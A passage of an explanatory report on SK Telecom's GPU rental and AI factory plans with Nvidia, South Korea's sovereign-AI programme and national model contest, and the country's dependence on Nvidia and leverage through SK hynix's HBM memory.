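SK Telecom already rents out GPUs. It started with Nvidia's H100s in December 2024 and added the Haein cluster in August 2025, as Financial News' *SKT Launches 'Haein' GPU Cluster Based on B200* (2025) reported. SK Telecom also provides software to manage the cluster. According to its *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026), one user is the government's programme to develop Korean AI models.

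With the Manufacturing AI Cloud, a small manufacturer or robotics start-up could use Omniverse on SK's GPUs instead of buying its own. SK Group argues that a service inside South Korea would give these firms better performance and data security than an overseas data centre. Data security could matter a great deal to a manufacturer, since a detailed digital twin of its plant would reveal how it makes its products. SK and Nvidia also plan to support AI start-ups together with venture capital firms, including IMM Investment. SK does not appear to have published prices for the cloud or named an outside customer.

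SK Telecom also wants to turn what it learns in SK hynix's fabs into new services for other businesses. In October 2026 it set up a temporary team, Hy-TF, to develop these services and to improve SK hynix's digital twins and data platform, according to 박 (2026), in *[단독] SK텔레콤, 하이닉스 AI협력 전담 'Hy-TF' 가동...TF장에 유경상 CIC장*. Other manufacturers will probably want to know how much the twins have saved SK hynix before they pay for their own.

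Rental matters most for the other 48,000 or so GPUs. Nvidia assigned the digital twins and the agents to the initial 2,000, and SK has not described an internal use that would obviously use the rest. Much of the AI factory will therefore depend on outside customers or on training and running large models. The AI cloud that SK Telecom and Nvidia announced in June 2026 has the same broad market. Nvidia lists companies across South Korea as customers and the rest of Asia as a later aim.

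## How does the AI factory serve South Korea's sovereign-AI plans?

The South Korean government wants the country to rank among the world's top three AI powers, with the United States and China. Its plan includes "sovereign AI", which means AI models, data and computing under the country's own control. SK's AI factory is a private project, separate from the 50,000 or so GPUs that the government is obtaining. Its clearest link to the national plan is Nvidia's promise that the developers of Korea's national AI models will be able to use it. No terms for that access seem to be public, and the contest to build those models is due to end before the factory opens.

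### The government's own GPUs

In October 2025, Nvidia announced the government's share of the GPUs and said they would be hosted by the Korean companies Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao and a planned National AI Computing Center. The government will buy 35,000 GPUs directly and get 15,000 through the center, according to *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026). In November 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government had secured computing capacity equal to about 21,000 B200s and expected the rest by early 2027.

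| Part of the government's share | GPUs | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 supplementary budget | 10,104 | in the country, across 215 projects |
| 2026 purchase, including Vera Rubin | about 10,000 | three companies chosen in June to supply them |
| Remaining direct purchases | roughly 15,000 | expected by early 2027 |
| National AI Computing Center | 15,000 | building work began in August |

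Bae's date probably covers only the direct purchases. 양 (2026), in *정부 "젠슨 황 사임에도 엔비디아 GPU 26만장 공급 예정대로"*, counted the 21,000 towards the 35,000 that the government is buying itself. 한 (2026) reported in *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공* that builders broke ground on the center in Haenam, in the south-west, only in August. Having 15,000 GPUs running there by early 2027 would be very fast.

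"Secured" also seems to include GPUs that are still on order. The 2026 purchase has a budget of about 2 trillion won, according to *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026). That is about 200 million won ($150,000) per GPU, roughly four times the price Cheon reported for a GB200, but the budget also covers installing and running the GPUs.

It is less clear how many of the first 10,104 GPUs are in use. Only 51.8% were in use in September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which cited the Korean news agency Newsis. In November, the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the GPUs from that budget had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). Use may have risen in between, or Ryu may have counted every GPU that a project had received as in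 use.

If nearly 5,000 government GPUs were idle, SK may find it harder than expected to rent out tens of thousands more in South Korea. But slow allocation could also leave GPUs idle, even when demand is high. Price is another possible reason. In June, 메트로신문's *GPU 1만장 시대 열리지만…AI 기업들 "비용 부담은 여전"* (2026) reported that the industry cared more about the cost of using GPUs and access to them than about how many the government bought.

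### The contest to build a national model

The science ministry runs the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, a contest in which Korean teams build large general-purpose models with government support and some teams are eliminated after each round. It began in 2025 with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026, and the start-up Motif Technologies then joined through an extra selection. The ministry eliminated Motif in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

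The second round was scored out of 100 points, with 40 for benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a global comparison of models, counted for 25 of those, and a test by Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA) counted for 15. Ten outside experts gave up to 35 points for technology, results and likely impact, and checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence. As users, 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public gave up to 25 points, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

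At first, the ministry named only the three teams that advanced. It published the full scores on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The table gives the scores reported in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
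| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif (eliminated) | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

SK Telecom came first, but only 1.6 points ahead of third place. It did best on the NIA test, which includes Korean and mathematics, and with the heads of start-ups. Of its benchmark points, 13.4 came from the NIA test and the remaining 8.8 came from the global index, which was worth 25. The four teams averaged 9.48 on that index.

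Motif's model had the best result on that index. The ministry said it ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. The contest therefore dropped the model with the best evidence for a top-three claim. Ryu explained that Motif had scored lower on usability and applicability. Those are reasonable criteria if the government wants a model that Korean companies will use, but that goal differs from matching the leading American and Chinese models.

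### SK Telecom's models and the computing they need

SK Telecom entered A.X K1 in the first round and its successor, A.X K2, in the second. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and A.X K2 has 688 billion, according to Telecompaper's *SKT releases 688 Bn-parameter AI model for industrial and consumer use*. SK Telecom said A.X K2 scored 32.2 percentage points higher on average across 14 benchmarks.

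SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on about 8.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 10 trillion for the older A.X K1. *독파모 2차 나선 SKT 'A.X K2'…성능 향상 비결은 데이터 '옥석 가리기'* (서, 2026) reports that the company had collected 16.2 trillion tokens and chose documents for their educational value and difficulty. SK Telecom has supplied the defence ministry with three compressed versions of A.X K1 and hopes to supply A.X K2 as well. A.X K2 is also the main model in the company's entry to "AI for All", a government scheme for free public AI services.

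The ministry provided about 768 B200s in the first half of 2026 and planned about 1,000 for the second half. Lee's report leaves it unclear whether each team gets that many or the teams share them. Either way, the number is tiny beside 50,000, so it is worth working out how much computing a model like A.X K2 needs. It uses only 33 billion of its parameters for each token, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

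6 × 33 billion × 8.5 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used for training. If each sustains a third of that rate, 1,000 B200s would take about a month to complete the final training run. This estimate leaves out experiments and failed runs, which can use much more computing than the final run.

SK Telecom therefore doesn't need a 50,000-GPU factory to train another model of this size, but it could use one to train a much larger model. *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨"* (안, 2026) reported that the next model will have trillions of parameters. In August the ministry was also considering separate support for "frontier-level" models, meaning those that could compete with the best in the world.

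### Nvidia's promise of access

Nvidia wrote in October 2025 that SK's AI factory "will be available" to developers in the national project. It gave no price and no number of reserved GPUs, and did not say who would get priority if demand exceeded supply. SK Group left the promise out of its own release that day. Neither SK nor the ministry appears to have published any terms since.

The first phase of the AI factory is due in late 2027, too late to help any team become one of the ministry's final two. In July 2026, 서 reported that the ministry would choose them at the end of the year, while 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, put the decision in early 2027. The factory could help the winners afterwards, but in August 2026 the ministry had yet to decide whether to continue the project beyond its third round.

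LG and Upstage might also hesitate to train their models on a competitor's machines. Upstage may be less reluctant, since it joined an SK Telecom-led group bidding to build a cybersecurity model for the government.

SK Telecom can already use its Haein cluster, which does on a small scale what Nvidia promised for the AI factory. The ministry selected Haein for a GPU rental programme that supports the national project, according to DigitalToday's *SKT Haein GPU cluster wins GLOMO best cloud solution award*. SK Telecom therefore both competes in the project and supplies computing for it. The company named the cluster after Haeinsa, the temple that houses the Tripitaka Koreana, a collection of more than 80,000 Buddhist scriptures, to mark the cluster's intended place in the country's AI infrastructure.

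### Dependence on American suppliers

SK calls its computing sovereign because the machines are in South Korea and a Korean company runs them. In *SK Accelerates AI Transformation in Manufacturing with AI Factory Powered by NVIDIA* (2025), SK Group said it alone would build and operate the Manufacturing AI Cloud. Kim Tae-yoon, who leads SK Telecom's work on foundation models, said customers in defence, government and manufacturing would run the model on a closed system inside their own organisation, so that confidential data never leaves. That is probably the strongest form of data control SK offers, but a customer with its own servers doesn't need the AI factory for it.

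Nvidia supplies the factory's GPUs and the Omniverse software for its digital twins. Nvidia announced in June 2026 that SK Telecom had also used its Nemotron datasets to train A.X K1. If Nvidia stopped selling to South Korea, SK could keep running the GPUs it had, but it would struggle to replace or add to them. The US government could also restrict sales, since it can require licences for exports of advanced chips. President Trump's remark in November 2025 about keeping the best chips in the US caused concern in South Korea.

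AWS will run the servers in Ulsan, which creates a further problem. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Customers could reduce the risk by encrypting their data with keys that only they hold.

Much of the later capacity may go to foreign customers. Nvidia said in July 2026 that SK Telecom's 2-gigawatt factory would serve "global compute demand". According to SK Telecom, its chief executive, Jung Jaihun, had said in November 2025 that the company wanted to attract foreign capital and make South Korea Asia's biggest AI hub. Foreign customers could help pay for data centres that Korean demand alone would not support. But Korean developers can't use GPUs that SK has rented to others, so the sites' value to South Korea's sovereign-AI plans depends on how much capacity SK keeps for local users.

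Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 exposed this dependence. On 13 November the science ministry said Nvidia Korea had confirmed that the company, not Huang personally, had committed to the 260,000 GPUs. But a day later Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals "were a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and an unnamed industry official told Nam that South Korea might need to check whether verbal commitments would lead to deliveries.

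The presidential AI strategy committee had also held an emergency meeting on the country's GPU supply on 13 November. It agreed to consider using a wider mix of computing hardware, including Korean-made neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips designed specifically for AI. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said the government would try to use the uncertainty to strengthen the country's AI industry (안 and 최, 2026, *젠슨 황 사퇴에 韓 정부도 긴급 대응⋯GPU·AI 협력 영향 점검*).

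In September the government moved to run AI tools for civil servants on Korean NPUs and compare their performance and cost with those of GPUs, according to *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도* (한, 2026). Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. These efforts could reduce the number of Nvidia GPUs the country needs for running trained models, but training a large model on Korean chips would be harder. The ministry and Nvidia also plan to connect Korean AI chips to Nvidia's platform through NVLink, which Nvidia controls. This would allow Korean chips to be used in systems built around Nvidia's GPUs.

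Nvidia is becoming an investor as well as a supplier. On 6 November it paid 1.34 trillion won for 4.13% of Naver, whose cloud company hosts some of the government's GPUs.

### What SK hynix's memory gives South Korea in return

Nvidia depends on South Korea too, for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A GPU can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies the data. HBM is fast because its chips are stacked, with thousands of short connections to the GPU. Nvidia designs its main data-centre GPUs around HBM and can't simply fit ordinary memory instead. According to Nvidia, Huang said in July 2026 that the company could not have invented its AI supercomputers without "the invention of HBM memory in Korea".

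SK hynix sells high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Nvidia, and SK Telecom plans to buy Nvidia GPUs that contain it. The planned 2-gigawatt factory will use Vera Rubin GPUs with SK hynix's HBM4, the latest generation. The Manufacturing AI Cloud's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs use GDDR7 instead of HBM.

In the letters of intent of July 2026, Nvidia and SK hynix agreed to a long-term partnership to develop future AI memory together and give Nvidia a stable supply of it. The partnership makes Nvidia more likely to design later GPUs around SK hynix's memory. The companies published no volume, price or duration, so it is hard to tell how much either has given up.

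The partnership probably gives SK some bargaining power, though less than the importance of HBM suggests. Nvidia can also buy HBM from Samsung and the American company Micron, and SK hynix would lose a major customer if it held back supply. A long-term agreement makes any threat to do so weaker. SK could have asked for priority on GPUs in exchange, but Kan, Wang and Patel found no preferential allocation in the companies' announcements. A deal with Nvidia also wouldn't protect SK if the US government restricted exports.

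South Korea as a whole has a stronger position, because Samsung is Korean too. But Samsung and SK hynix compete for Nvidia's orders, and the government can't easily use their memory as leverage because private companies own it. SK would use any priority it won for its own data centres first. Upstage or a small manufacturer would benefit only if SK then rented them the GPUs at a price they could afford.
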